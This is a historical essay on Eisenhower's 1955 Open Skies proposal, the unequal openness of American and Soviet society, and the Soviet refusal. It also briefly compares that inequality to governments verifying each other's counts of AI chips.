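# Eisenhower's Open Skies Proposal and Unequal Openness in Arms Verification, from 1955 to AI Chip Accounting

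## Open and closed societies in arms inspection before 1955

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to exchange military blueprints with the Soviet Union and to let each country photograph the other from the air. The Soviet Union rejected the offer, which became known as the Open Skies proposal. Its terms were the same for both countries, but the United States was already more open. Soviet officers there could buy aerial photographs of Boston, while Americans in Moscow had trouble finding decent maps. Negotiators repeatedly faced this difference for the rest of the Cold War.

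Verification means collecting and assessing evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. One way to get that evidence is inspection, in which people or instruments examine a place, on site or from the air, with the owner's consent. A government can also learn a good deal without inspection, from published figures, travelers and defectors.

Disarmament depends on verification more than most agreements do, because a breach can be fatal before anyone notices it. If two states promise to scrap their bombs, and one secretly keeps twenty while the other scraps everything, the first can dictate terms. Each state knows this, so each has a reason to hide a few bombs unless it can find any the other has hidden. Even an honest state cannot prove that it has scrapped all its bombs. Charles Wilson, Eisenhower's defense secretary, called inspection the essence of any disarmament plan, according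 to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955).

A state can tolerate more cheating on an arms agreement if it keeps weapons of its own. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, made this point to the National Security Council (NSC) on 26 May 1955, as recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). He wanted the United States to stop proposing the abolition of nuclear weapons, and Eisenhower agreed that a ban offered little chance of removing the danger. A few hidden bombs would have been a disaster under a total ban, but under Stassen's plan the United States would keep its arsenal and would not have to worry much if the Soviets smuggled a few to China.

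Asymmetric openness means that one side of an agreement is already much easier to observe than the other, so equal inspection yields unequal gains. In a hypothetical case, two countries have a hundred military sites each. Outsiders can locate eighty in the open country from maps and newspapers, but only ten in the closed one. If a treaty opens every site on both sides, the closed country reveals ninety secret sites and learns of only twenty in return.

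The same inequality may matter for AI chips, the processors built for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Huawei's Ascend series. Two governments that agreed to limit these chips would each need to know how many the other had. Chip accounting takes the number of chips a state held at the start of a period, adds those it produced and imported, subtracts those it exported and retired, and compares the result with the number installed. Outsiders can see less of the Chinese industry than of the American one, much of which reports publicly, so one side might learn far more than the other from an equal exchange of figures.

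### What Soviet officials could buy in the United States

The best inventory of Soviet access comes from two interagency security committees that wanted to cut it off. In June 1954 the committees, one of them under FBI director J. Edgar Hoover, reported to the NSC on Soviet-bloc diplomats who were collecting unclassified material by purchase or request. The report survives in a CIA document with a garbled title, *List of Reports and Memosjune Recommending Certain Restrictive Measures* (1954).

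Its appendix lists information that Soviet officials collected in the United States. In October 1953 men from the Soviet military attaché's office bought 15 aerial photographs of Minneapolis and St. Paul. The following April one of them bought 29 of Boston and five of Newport, Rhode Island. Embassy staff bought every published topographic map of the area around Washington, then ordered complete coverage of Michigan, Illinois and Kentucky. Others returned from their travels with telephone directories, street guides and a railway atlas of the whole United States. At an Armed Forces Day exhibition at Bolling Air Force Base in May 1954, Soviet officers took notes and filmed a Nike guided missile.

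The attachés' offices collected at least as much technical material. Over four months in 1953, the naval attaché's office ordered 156 documents on microfilm from the Library of Congress for $397.75, on subjects that included armor plate, explosives and supersonic wind tunnels. The air attaché's office ordered another 133 research reports, which the government had commissioned for the armed services. A military attaché's representative wrote to 48 companies for catalogues and brochures. The naval office also asked the Commerce Department for its regular bulletin of proposed government purchases and contract awards. Over a few years, a reader of that bulletin could have learned roughly which companies were making what for the Pentagon.

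Hoover's committees excluded newspapers, books and technical journals from their definition of the problem because anyone could buy them. Congress also published transcripts of its hearings on the military budget, with the secret passages removed, and companies with public shareholders issued annual reports. No single item revealed much, but the committees worried that anyone who gathered and analyzed enough of this material would have a picture of American vulnerability that the government kept highly classified in its own files.

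Many sellers refused Soviet requests, and eight firms left an order for views of Philadelphia unfilled. The United States expelled Leonid Pivnev, an assistant air attaché, for offering a Washington photographer $700 to rent an airplane and photograph New York City to his specifications, according to *Soviet-Bloc Intelligence Activities*, a 1960 text that drew on FBI surveillance. That text and the 1954 report do not always match. The 1960 text says Soviet officials bought photographs that covered an Air Force base in Texas, while the 1954 report says they asked for a picture of Carswell Air Force Base and failed to get it. The 1960 text also gives three photographs of Boston and Newport, where the 1954 report gives 34. Both texts were written to make a case, so the individual counts deserve some caution, but the general picture that photographs were easy to buy does not depend on them.

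In January 1955 the United States tried to reduce the imbalance in openness by restricting Soviet access. An NSC directive of 3 January, which mirrored Soviet restrictions, put most ports, coastlines and weapons facilities off-limits to Soviet travelers, along with industrial centers and several cities in the segregated South, as Slate's *Cold War Map Shows Areas Prohibited to Soviet Travelers in the United States* (2013) recounts. At the end of the month the State Department also barred Soviet citizens from acquiring aerial photographs, except those in newspapers, journals, atlases and books on general sale. This exemption was hard to avoid, because Hoover's committees had already concluded that censorship at the source, on the scale required, was not feasible in peacetime.

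The State Department had predicted in 1954 that such measures would be little more than a serious inconvenience, because Soviet intelligence could get the same material through agents, third parties or the mail. According to *Soviet-Bloc Intelligence Activities*, one month after the ban on photographs a Soviet official in Mexico was negotiating with a resident of the American west coast for pictures of 45 cities, 19 of them near bases of the Strategic Air Command, the American nuclear bomber force. The United States had copied the Soviet rules, but to get Soviet secrecy it would also have had to change how its shops, libraries and Congress worked.

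### What American planners could not see

American agencies had much less information about the Soviet bloc. According to an internal CIA history, the Iron Curtain had cut off ordinary reporting from the bloc, including official economic data. The main source of current intelligence on Soviet military installations was the interrogation of prisoners of war who had returned from Soviet captivity, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. American agencies also questioned German scientists whom the Soviets had taken east after the war and were now releasing. These witnesses had only fragmentary knowledge, and it went out of date. A prisoner could describe the factory where he had worked in 1949 but not what it was making in 1955, and there would be no new witnesses once the last Germans had returned home.

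Travel helped somewhat. By mid-1954 the Soviet government had declared about 28 percent of its territory off-limits to American embassy staff. Closed cities blocked the approach to further areas, which brought the inaccessible share to about 34 percent, down from about 80 percent before June 1953. But a diplomat who reached an open city still could not record much of use. Soviet rules of February 1954 allowed foreigners to photograph theaters, parks and monuments. They prohibited pictures of military objects, ports, railway junctions, bridges, power stations, laboratories and industrial plants, which are more or less the things a target planner wants to see. They also banned photography from aircraft and panoramic views of industrial cities.

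Even maps of the Soviet Union took effort to get. An American trying to buy them for Washington complained, in a letter in the CIA's files, that the selection in Moscow was haphazard and limited. An Air Force officer had found a map of the Khabarovsk region only by going to Khabarovsk, in the Soviet Far East. The letter's writer wanted travel money so he could try more shops in the provinces.

Soviet weapons programs were even harder to learn about. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* describes their structural details as the most closely held information in the Soviet Union. This secrecy contributed to the "bomber gap" of 1955 to 1958, an American fear that the Soviets were pulling ahead in long-range bombers. Analysts later traced the scare to a deception at the 1955 Aviation Day display, where the Soviets showed the M-4 Bison, a heavy bomber that seemed nearly to match the American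 B-52. Americans had so little evidence from Soviet factories that one display could distort their estimate of the whole bomber force. Soviet officers also attended American air shows, but they could check what they saw against contract notices and company brochures.

Nobody in Washington had measured the overall gap in knowledge. Hoover's committees asked the State Department for a list of what American representatives were collecting in the Soviet bloc, but the department did not supply one. The CIA file therefore has detailed information on Soviet collection and little on American collection. The State Department accepted that Americans could not get comparable maps and reports, but it warned against concluding that their own collection was worth little. It also doubted that the Soviet purchases mattered as much as they once would have, because the pilot of a bomber with a thermonuclear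 weapon needed only to find the general area of his target. These are fair objections to the more alarmed passages of the report, but they don't remove the basic inequality. If the second objection is right, the inequality hurt the United States more, because the Soviets already knew the general locations of American targets, while the Americans often lacked that information about Soviet targets.

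### Inspection from the Baruch Plan to 1955

Inspection had divided the United States and the Soviet Union since the first attempt to control the atomic bomb. In June 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mining. Its inspectors would have free access, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

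The Soviet Union answered with a draft convention to prohibit the production and use of atomic weapons, dated 19 June 1946 in *The USSR Proposes Disarmament*, a Soviet collection of documents (Potyarkin and Kortunov, 1986). The draft reversed the order by having states ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks before working out the controls.

Each sequence put the burden on the other side. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines, laboratories and industrial regions to foreigners while the United States still had atomic bombs it could use against them. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its atomic weapons without being able to check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb, which it was. The Soviet control proposals of June 1947 accepted some inspection, but mainly periodic visits to facilities that would stay in national hands. Western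 governments objected that a state planning to cheat would do so elsewhere. A Soviet proposal of September 1948 to cut the great powers' armaments and armed forces by one third had a similar weakness, since nobody could verify the cut without knowing the starting numbers.

As both countries produced more fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that makes a bomb explode, inspectors had less hope of accounting for all of it because it takes up little space. Boulden's *Open Skies* (1990) describes how these difficulties led negotiators to shift from controlling fissile material toward cutting troops and conventional arms. Soviet policy was also loosening after Stalin's death. Clemens and Griffiths, in a study for MIT, date the visible change to September 1954.

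### The Soviet plan of 10 May 1955

On 10 May 1955, the day the Western powers invited the Soviet Union to the Geneva summit, the Soviet government submitted a broad disarmament plan to the United Nations. *Soviet Union proposes peaceful co-existence* (1955), a pamphlet published in New York, contained the full text, and its subtitle listed a ban on atomic arms, progressive disarmament and "strict international control and inspection." The plan proposed equal troop ceilings for the two powers, and the State Department was still holding the Soviets to that principle in a 1957 memorandum.

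The new element was a network of ground control posts. International observers at large ports, railway junctions, main highways and airfields would watch for dangerous concentrations of forces. Khrushchev told Eisenhower at Geneva that the posts were meant to reveal any forward movement of national forces. An army must load trains and ships before invading, so a few hundred people at the right junctions might give days of warning without entering a barracks or a factory.

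Boulden considers the plan a long step toward Western ideas about inspection. The first official Western comment, reported in the Christchurch Press's *Comment on Plan* (1955), was guarded. A spokesman called for close study and said that some proposals, such as withdrawing troops from Germany, lay outside the remit of the UN's disarmament subcommittee. Eisenhower thought the inspection posts impractical because they would need too many inspectors. He also took Khrushchev's explanation as a sign that the Russians were preoccupied with land war.

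He had a point, because the posts suited a country that had suffered a land invasion in 1941 and would have done much less to guard against the surprise Americans feared most, a nuclear strike by bombers from deep inside Soviet territory. An observer at a railway junction cannot tell how many bombers a factory is turning out. Still, even Moscow's own plan would have given the United States more new information than the Soviet Union, though fixed posts kept the difference small. Before January 1955, Soviet observers could have learned a lot about an American port by going there with a camera, while a permanent American presence at a Soviet rail junction would have been new.

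Washington was meanwhile working on its own version of early warning. The plan Stassen outlined to the NSC on 26 May required each country to report flights, troop movements and submarine activity in advance. If inspectors found an unreported movement, the omission would itself be evidence of hostile intent. Stassen wanted Americans and Soviets on the inspection commissions and rejected neutral commissions like the one that supervised the Korean armistice. Eisenhower went further and said an international commission should have the right to set up radar anywhere in the world.

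## The Open Skies proposal of July 1955

### From Quantico to Geneva

When the Western powers invited the Soviet Union to Geneva, the United States had not yet decided what to propose there. Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to Eisenhower, gathered experts at the Marine base at Quantico, Virginia, to find ideas. Walt Rostow, an economic historian at MIT, chaired this Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel, according to the State Department's *Discussions at Washington, New York, and San Francisco* (1955).

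According to Boulden, the panel thought the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in most kinds of military power but risked losing that lead over the next five years. The panel wanted a summit proposal that would show whether the Soviets were serious about disarmament. If they were not, the United States could start a large program of military spending to stay ahead. An arms agreement was worth little without inspection, so the panel made inspection the test of Soviet seriousness. Max Millikan of MIT suggested mutual inspection from the air, an idea he had heard at an arms control session in Cambridge.

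The panel's report of 10 June recommended two agreements. Under the first, countries would inspect each other's military installations and weapons, but would not limit arms until they knew whether such inspection was feasible. The second would let aircraft of any nationality fly over any country for peaceful purposes, after registration and inspection at control points. Eisenhower's offer combined these agreements, but it covered only two countries, and the flights were openly for military photography.

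The report circulated widely, but aerial inspection won little support at first. In a staff memorandum, *Report of the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel* (1955), Lieutenant Colonel P. J. Corso complained that the report contained unrealistic proposals throughout. He objected to the panel's view that arms control depended on trust, arguing that Communists could not be trusted. His distrust was a better argument for inspection than against it, since a government that trusted the Soviets would have less need for aerial photographs.

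John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, had his own doubts about the idea, and he feared that the United States would propose something for the sake of the moment and regret it later. He also disliked taking foreign policy from Rockefeller. On 12 July Rockefeller left Dulles a booklet for the President called "Psychological Strategy at Geneva," and Dulles found that many of its proposals conflicted with State Department policy. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1955), Dulles said he did not want to be secretary of state under a president who took his advice from private advisers. Rockefeller offered to resign if he had no real role. Neither man mentioned aerial inspection in that conversation, so the quarrel may have had little to do with Dulles's doubts about the plan.

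Rockefeller went to Paris to be close to the summit and won over Admiral Arthur Radford, who headed the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Wilson's deputy, Robert Anderson. On 19 July they joined Stassen and General Alfred Gruenther, NATO's commander in Europe, in recommending the idea to Eisenhower by telegram, according to an editors' note to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference*.

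By then Eisenhower needed little persuading. At breakfast the next morning, he told Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, that he would agree to mutual flights over the United States and the Soviet Union, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President’s Breakfast* (1955). The breakfast began half an hour before Rockefeller and Stassen arrived in Geneva.

The advisers from Paris met Eisenhower and Dulles at six that evening. According to the account by Livingston Merchant, the assistant secretary of state for European affairs, in the State Department's *July 20, 1955* (1955), no one argued against the plan, but they debated how to present it. Merchant thought the world would expect the President to discuss disarmament at some length, so he wanted Open Skies to be one section of a general statement or a separate speech later in the session. Eisenhower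 agreed to open with a general statement but apparently did not decide that evening when to introduce the offer. By then Dulles had come to support the plan, which Boulden attributes to its potential for "drama and substance" without any risk to the United States.

### The speech of 21 July

Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, chaired the meeting on the afternoon of 21 July. He opened the discussion of disarmament by asking what the Western governments thought of the Soviet plan of 10 May. He also proposed that the four powers promise not to be the first to use nuclear weapons.

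Eisenhower began his reply by saying that nobody had found a scientific method to make certain a country had eliminated its nuclear weapons, or an accounting method to reveal what it really spent on arms. Many past disarmament proposals therefore went further than inspection could support, and he wanted the UN's disarmament subcommittee to study inspection first.

He then turned to the Soviet delegates and proposed that the two countries give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments, from beginning to end." Each would also provide facilities for the other to take unlimited aerial photographs of its territory and bring them home to study. He wanted to start immediately. Arms cuts would come later, and only as far as a tested inspection system could guarantee them.

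Eisenhower told the conference that he had been searching his heart and mind for something that would prove American sincerity. Boulden says he spoke partly off the cuff, so he may have chosen the words as he went, but the delegation had planned for the offer to look spontaneous. Dulles wrote in *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*, which he drafted on 20 July, that nobody in Washington should suggest the move was premeditated. The delegation gave the British and French only hints of the plan, although Eden had heard Eisenhower's remark at breakfast.

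Dulles did allow the department to tell two or three trusted congressional leaders. It told seven and replied that it expected no difficulties. The briefings stayed secret enough to mislead James Reston, the Washington bureau chief of the New York Times. In Time's *IKE'S PROPOSAL*, a collection of press reactions, Reston said the greatest surprise was that Eisenhower had apparently not explored the idea in any detail with Congress. He also said the plan was illegal under American law.

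### How the exchange would have worked

The speech settled few practical details. The UN's disarmament subcommittee, made up of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada, began meeting on 29 August. The American delegation gave it an outline of how Open Skies might work, and Boulden describes the outline's terms.

Each government would first describe its own forces in a "blueprint". It would identify all major land, sea and air units, including organized reserves and paramilitary forces, and give their strength, command structure, location and equipment. It would also list all military plants and installations, with their locations. It would omit nuclear weapon designs, as Stassen and Eisenhower had agreed at the NSC meeting of 28 July.

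The two governments would deliver this information in stages, on an agreed schedule, with both handing over similar types at the same time. This would keep either side from collecting the other's list of airfields, for example, and then refusing to supply its own.

Spot checks could begin immediately. Observers would be posted with each country's land, sea and air forces and at key points on the ground, where they could compare what they saw with what the government had declared. The Americans took the idea of posts at key points from the Soviet plan of 10 May. Eisenhower had called those posts impractical, but he told the NSC that he would accept some of the Soviet inspection proposals if that helped his own.

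Aircraft would supplement the observers. Each country could fly as many reconnaissance missions over the other as it wanted, using its own aircraft and equipment. The host country would have a representative aboard every flight and would provide ground sites to support the missions. The two countries would still have to negotiate entry and exit points, air traffic control, and the clearance of aircraft and crews.

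The lists and the flights were more useful together than apart. Suppose the Soviet Union declared 60 military airfields and an American photograph showed a 61st. Leaving it off the list would be a breach, whatever the Soviets kept there. Stassen had reasoned the same way in May about unreported troop movements. The flights would have let the Americans check the list instead of taking the Soviet government's word that it was complete, and the list would have given them a declaration to compare with photographs of thousands of sites.

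The flights worried William Knowland, the Senate Republican leader and one of seven members of Congress who had known of the plan in advance. He imagined hundreds of Soviet planes on "peaceful" reconnaissance over the United States all dropping nuclear bombs at once. According to the State Department record, Dulles told the NSC on 28 July that the plan might need relatively few aircraft. A limit on numbers would have addressed Knowland's fear better than that estimate, but the outline allowed unlimited flights.

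The schedule for exchanging information also could not ensure that what each side handed over was equally valuable to the other, even if the types of information matched. If both governments had delivered their lists of bomber bases in the same week, American officers would have seen many of the names for the first time, while Soviet officers could have checked much of the American list against maps they had already bought.

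### What each side stood to gain

Eisenhower understood this before he made the offer. At breakfast on 20 July, he said that the United States had no Iron Curtain, so the Russians already knew what its installations were and where. He did not think the United States would lose anything by allowing overflights. His example was the Smyth report, the American government's official account of the atomic bomb project, published in 1945. He said it contained a complete map of Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington State, which he called "a perfect bomber's map." When Dulles worried about Soviet flights during war games, Eisenhower said he would just as soon let the Soviets watch.

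That conversation was about what the United States would lose. In a telegram the same day, Dulles addressed the gains, saying American military advisers agreed that "we would gain more information than would Soviets." Radford was enthusiastic. The telegram is the clearest evidence from before the speech that American officials knew the exchange would be unequal and saw that as an advantage.

Two blunter remarks by Eisenhower are harder to date. The historian Marc Trachtenberg quotes them in *U.S. Arms Control Policy under Eisenhower*, an appendix to his work on the Cold War. In one, Eisenhower described the purpose of Open Skies as proposing something "that we can do in our own advantage." In the other, he said overflights would undoubtedly benefit the United States more, because it knew very little about Soviet installations. Trachtenberg supports both quotations with a single note that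 cites four meetings:

| Meeting | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Breakfast with Eden, 20 July 1955 | Eisenhower says the United States would lose nothing, but the record contains neither quotation |
| Eisenhower, Dulles and others, dated 20 July 1957 in the note | Probably the delegation meeting on the evening of 20 July 1955 |
| Dulles and Adenauer, the West German chancellor, 28 May 1957 | Almost two years after the speech |
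| Special NSC meeting, 18 February 1960 | More than four years after the speech |

The 1957 date in the second row looks like a misprint, because the page Trachtenberg cites falls among the Geneva papers of 20 July 1955. One or both quotations may come from that evening, but they could also come from 1957 or 1960, when Eisenhower already knew the Soviets had refused. They are therefore weak evidence of what he intended in 1955. The case that he knew the offer was one-sided can rest on the breakfast and Dulles's telegram instead.

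Some Americans thought the plan would favor the Soviet Union. The Chicago Tribune, in Time's collection, argued that it would give Soviet war planners the information they needed for a surprise attack. The Tribune had a point, at least about the blueprints. Soviet officers could buy street maps and photographs of Boston, but not an official list of every major American unit with its strength and chain of command. Eisenhower's claim that the United States would lose nothing was about the location of its installations, and the August outline covered much more.

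The Tribune had also raised the transparency-security trade-off: information that proves compliance may also help an opponent attack or gain an advantage. A photograph that shows Washington that Soviet bombers are on the ground also shows where to bomb them. Soviet planners would have taken this risk seriously. According to Trachtenberg, American defense policy under Eisenhower assumed that the United States might have to use nuclear weapons first, and hit hard enough to prevent a massive Soviet reply. Such a strike would require knowing where the Soviet bases were.

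### Whether the flights could stop a surprise attack

Eisenhower told the NSC on 28 July that the plan was meant to end the possibility of a massive surprise attack. Dulles said it could prevent nuclear war by making such an attack impossible, since no state would start a nuclear war unless it was certain of escaping a nuclear reply. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American nuclear bombers, disagreed, saying he could mount a surprise attack on Russia "no matter how much overflight was going on."

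LeMay's remark appears in the record of a telephone call from a Mr. Hoover on 30 September 1955, so it is probably secondhand. It also came ten weeks after the speech and is not evidence of what Eisenhower believed in July. It still deserves weight as a judgment of the plan, because LeMay would have had to carry out such an attack. He may have been thinking of how little a bomber force has to do in public before it takes off, since a photograph of a base taken in the morning cannot show an order to fly that night.

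Unlimited flights would have shortened the gaps, and the ground observers might have noticed crews loading bombs. But American officials later made a narrower claim in a paper published by the State Department, writing that Open Skies could have given timely warning of an attack by conventional ground or sea forces. The Soviet ground posts were meant to serve a similar purpose.

### Propaganda, a test or a first step

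Dulles wanted a propaganda success. At the breakfast with Eden, Harold Macmillan, the British foreign secretary, had warned that the Soviets would make headway in world opinion with their "ban the bomb" slogan. In his telegram, Dulles wrote that the offer would have a "spectacular appearance" and might take that advantage from the Soviets.

Trachtenberg goes further and treats Eisenhower's arms control policy as a charade. He argues that no serious limit on nuclear weapons was achievable, because the United States relied on nuclear superiority and the Soviets would accept only an agreement that gave them parity. In his account, American leaders generally understood this and made proposals mainly to satisfy world opinion. They took it for granted that the Soviets would probably refuse Open Skies because it was so one-sided.

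Many people did expect a refusal. Reston reported that other Western delegates saw no chance of acceptance, and the London News Chronicle thought Eisenhower was sincere but put his chances at almost nil. These expectations do not show that Eisenhower wanted a refusal, and Trachtenberg's argument is weak on this point. He shows convincingly that American leaders did not want to give up superiority, but Open Skies would not have required them to scrap any bombers, and it would have given them photographs they badly wanted. If the plan favored the United States as much as Trachtenberg says, Eisenhower had good reason to hope that the Soviets would accept it.

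The Tribune's version of the propaganda theory avoids this problem by assuming that acceptance would have hurt the United States, so Eisenhower must have been bluffing. But the breakfast record shows that he did not share this assumption, and neither did Dulles's advisers.

Boulden reads the proposal as a test of Soviet seriousness, which was how the Quantico panel had conceived it. Americans could therefore see a use for either answer, since acceptance would give the United States the information it wanted and refusal would give it a case for more military spending. The search for photographs could also have continued after a refusal, because the U-2 spy plane was already in development, as Allen Dulles later confirmed in *STATEMENT BY MR. ALLEN W. DULLES TO THE SENATE FOREIGN RELATIONS COMMITTEE*.

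The offer was, however, a poor test of Soviet intentions. A Soviet government planning a surprise attack would have refused it. So might a Soviet government that wanted disarmament but was weaker than the United States and relied on secrecy to protect its bases. Washington could not have told from a refusal which of the two it faced. It would have learned more from an offer that required similar sacrifices from both sides.

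Just after the speech, Eisenhower called the plan a first concrete step that would reduce fear and suspicion, according to *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet* (Bohlen, 1955), the American ambassador's record of the conversation. In his memoirs, which Boulden quotes, Eisenhower wrote that he devoted the rest of the conference to persuading Khrushchev, without success. Eisenhower had reason to present himself as sincere in his memoirs, but the secret record of the NSC meeting on 28 July supports him to some extent. He told the council that he had offered to accept the Soviet inspection plan if Khrushchev would accept his. Dulles, speaking in private but in front of the President, urged his colleagues not to follow up the proposal as if it were a propaganda stunt, and to wait at least a month before attacking the Soviets for not accepting it.

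The American outline in August is also easier to explain if Eisenhower wanted an agreement, because a government that wanted only publicity already had it and did not need to add the Soviet ground posts to its plan. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a detailed outline also helps a government appear sincere. Charles Appleby's 1987 dissertation, *Eisenhower and Arms Control, 1953-1961*, takes the policy much more seriously than Trachtenberg does, though Trachtenberg calls it the best study of the subject.

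Eisenhower's offer was probably both sincere and good propaganda. He thought mutual photography would make both countries safer, and he could propose it easily because he believed his own country had little left to hide. The Soviet Union would have had to give up far more secrecy. Khrushchev rejected the plan at the buffet that evening as little more than a way to gather intelligence, although, by Bohlen's account, he said he was convinced that Eisenhower was sincere.

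## The Soviet refusal and the search for equal inspection zones, 1955–1960

### What Khrushchev said at Geneva

Bohlen described the Soviet reaction at the buffet as "100 percent negative." Khrushchev said the exchange would do nothing for disarmament or security and would only let the two intelligence services confirm the fragmentary information they already had. Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defense minister, said that as a military man he agreed. Eisenhower told Zhukov that during the war he would have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs of enemy positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev replied that this was true in wartime.

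Eisenhower gave a harsher and better-known version in his memoirs, which Boulden quotes. He wrote that Khrushchev called the idea "nothing more than a bald espionage plot against the USSR," a phrase that does not appear in Bohlen's memorandum. The State Department's editors considered the two accounts essentially alike, and Khrushchev objects to intelligence gathering in both. But in Bohlen's version he complains about intelligence "on both sides," whereas in Eisenhower's he complains only about espionage against the USSR.

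According to the State Department record, Eisenhower told the National Security Council a week after the speech that Khrushchev had called the plan impractical and mainly propaganda, and had complained that it had nothing to do with reducing arms. Eisenhower did not mention espionage. Khrushchev may have used the phrase later in the conference, since Eisenhower kept trying to persuade him, but Bohlen's account is the safer source for what Khrushchev said on 21 July.

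Khrushchev does not say in any of these accounts that the plan favored the United States because American society was already open. Neither do Bulganin, Molotov or Gromyko in the statements that Boulden quotes. A Soviet reply of August 1957 came closest, accusing American and NATO commanders of wanting the fullest possible information on Soviet industrial and communications centers. But it did not compare what the Americans would learn with what Soviet officials could already find out in the United States, which would have been awkward to do in public. Soviet leaders may have made the comparison in private, but few records of their internal discussions are available, as the political scientists Coe and Vaynman point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019).

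Americans made the comparison themselves. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* (1956) gave the "real reason" for the refusal as "It would not be an equal bargain." It said that anyone could photograph 99 percent of the United States from a hired private airplane, and that the Russians had surely done so. American pictures of the Soviet Union were spotty, because fighters shot down aircraft that flew far past the border and camera balloons drifted with the wind. The article also suggested that Moscow might not want photographs of its forced-labor camps to circulate. These are sensible guesses, but the article acknowledged that it had no way to know what the Russians were thinking.

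### The objections and the replies

Bulganin had sounded encouraging on 21 July, but by early August he was arguing against the plan before the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament. On 19 September he set out his objections in a letter to Eisenhower. Scînteia Tineretului (1955), the newspaper of Romania's Communist youth union, published the text six days later, which suggests that Moscow wanted a wide audience for it. Eisenhower was ill and could send only a short answer. In *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (Eisenhower, 1955), he wrote that he was encouraged by the attention Bulganin was giving the proposal and would reply properly when his doctors allowed it.

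In August Bulganin called the flights ineffective, but by winter Soviet officials were calling them a menace that would identify targets for the American air force. In a 1956 letter to Bulganin, Eisenhower responded to the charge that he was proposing an intelligence operation by pointing out that the two sides would exchange information before the flights began. This did not answer the objection, because a list of Soviet air bases would have given the United States the targets before the first airplane took off.

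Eisenhower gave a better reply at the buffet, that such knowledge in peacetime would reassure both sides against surprise attack. That is true for a country that expects to survive a first strike or trusts its opponent not to launch one, but the Soviet Union could not count on either in 1955. A secret 1963 paper for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, cited by Coe and Vaynman, identified military vulnerability as the main Soviet concern about inspection, because access to Soviet territory might improve American targeting. According to the paper, Soviet leaders also objected to having any authority on their territory that they did not control.

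Boulden thinks the Soviets objected mainly because the plan did not reduce arms. Khrushchev told Eisenhower that it would leave armaments as they were and even envisaged an increase. Eisenhower answered that inspection would ease tensions and make cuts possible later. Canada was the first country to officially endorse the plan, and Paul Martin defended it on Canada's behalf, saying that "a partial answer is better than no answer at all."

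The United States had undercut this defense by backing away from cuts it had once proposed. In 1952 it had suggested limiting the American, Soviet and Chinese armed forces to between 1 million and 1.5 million men each, confident that the Communists would refuse. According to the Air & Space Forces Association article, the Soviets accepted the 1.5 million figure in May 1955. The United States would have had to abandon or thin out its overseas bases to comply, so it put its earlier positions on hold. Stassen then called Open Skies the gateway to disarmament, but he could not say what disarmament measures would follow, because the Pentagon, the State Department and his own office had not agreed on them.

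Molotov's counteroffer that autumn was no more useful. He said the Soviet Union would consider aerial photography in the final stage of an agreement that reduced armaments and abolished atomic weapons. Since both governments had admitted that nobody could enforce abolition, the final stage would never have come. In December the UN General Assembly voted 56 to 7 to give Open Skies priority, but it also asked for whatever disarmament was already feasible. Britain and France also wanted arms cuts, partly because their voters wanted them.

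Each government moved toward the other's position in 1956, but at different times. In February Bulganin dropped the word "final," and in March a Soviet plan allowed for aerial photography at some unspecified stage. That summer Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, offered to make aerial inspection part of disarmament instead of a precondition for it, and hinted that a small trial would be enough at first. By then Gromyko was calling the flights "notorious" and denying that they had anything to do with disarmament. He was angry that the Western powers had dropped the 1.5 million ceiling from their joint plan.

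Bulganin's complaint about American bases abroad was easier to meet. He wanted the photography to cover forces and installations in other countries. Within months the United States offered to include the overseas bases of both sides, which would have required other governments to permit flights over their territory. The Soviet Union still refused, and in 1957 it again accused the West of leaving out foreign bases.

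The last objection was that photographs would not work. Bulganin told the Supreme Soviet that both countries had vast territories "in which, if desired, one can conceal anything." The American writer of 1956 replied that enough trained interpreters could handle the film, and noted that the argument was hard to reconcile with the demand to photograph more countries. Bulganin could have been right about both concealment and targets, even though the two complaints seem to contradict each other. Photographs can help bombers find a large airfield and still miss a few weapons in a forest. Jules Moch, the French delegate, said in 1956 that aircraft would not detect properly camouflaged rocket platforms. The flights might therefore have been better at finding targets than at proving that a country had hidden nothing.

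Soviet secrecy may also have concealed weakness. A War on the Rocks commentary argues that Soviet security depended on hiding that weakness from the Americans. This would fit the "bomber gap," since American officers with photographs of every Soviet air base could have counted the bombers instead of guessing from an air show. No Soviet official is on record giving this reason, but British officials gave it between the world wars. Coe and Vaynman quote a 1932 Admiralty memorandum that opposed inspection because some stocks of war material were dangerously low and Britain was safe only while other countries did not know. If the Soviets reasoned the same way, their secrecy also carried a risk. Americans who knew how few bombers the Soviet Union had might have been readier to attack it, but they might also have built fewer of their own.

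### Equal inspection and unequal gains

The earlier example of two countries with 100 military sites each also applies to the superpowers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the Soviet Union already knows of 90 American sites and the United States knows of 20 Soviet ones. Full inspection would then reveal 10 new sites to the Soviets and 80 to the Americans.

Whether this is fair depends on what the treaty is supposed to make equal. Both countries open 100 sites and end up knowing all of each other's, but the United States gains eight times as much new information. An American could say that the treaty merely removes a Soviet head start. A Soviet official could argue that secrecy is a military asset like any other, and that his country would be giving up eight times as much of it.

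The ratio does not change if both countries open the same smaller share of their sites. If each opened half, chosen at random, the Soviets would learn of 5 new sites on average and the Americans 40. To give both sides 10 new sites, the United States would have to open all 100 of its sites and the Soviet Union only 12 or 13. The Americans would then know of 30 Soviet sites, which is not much use for checking Soviet compliance with an agreement.

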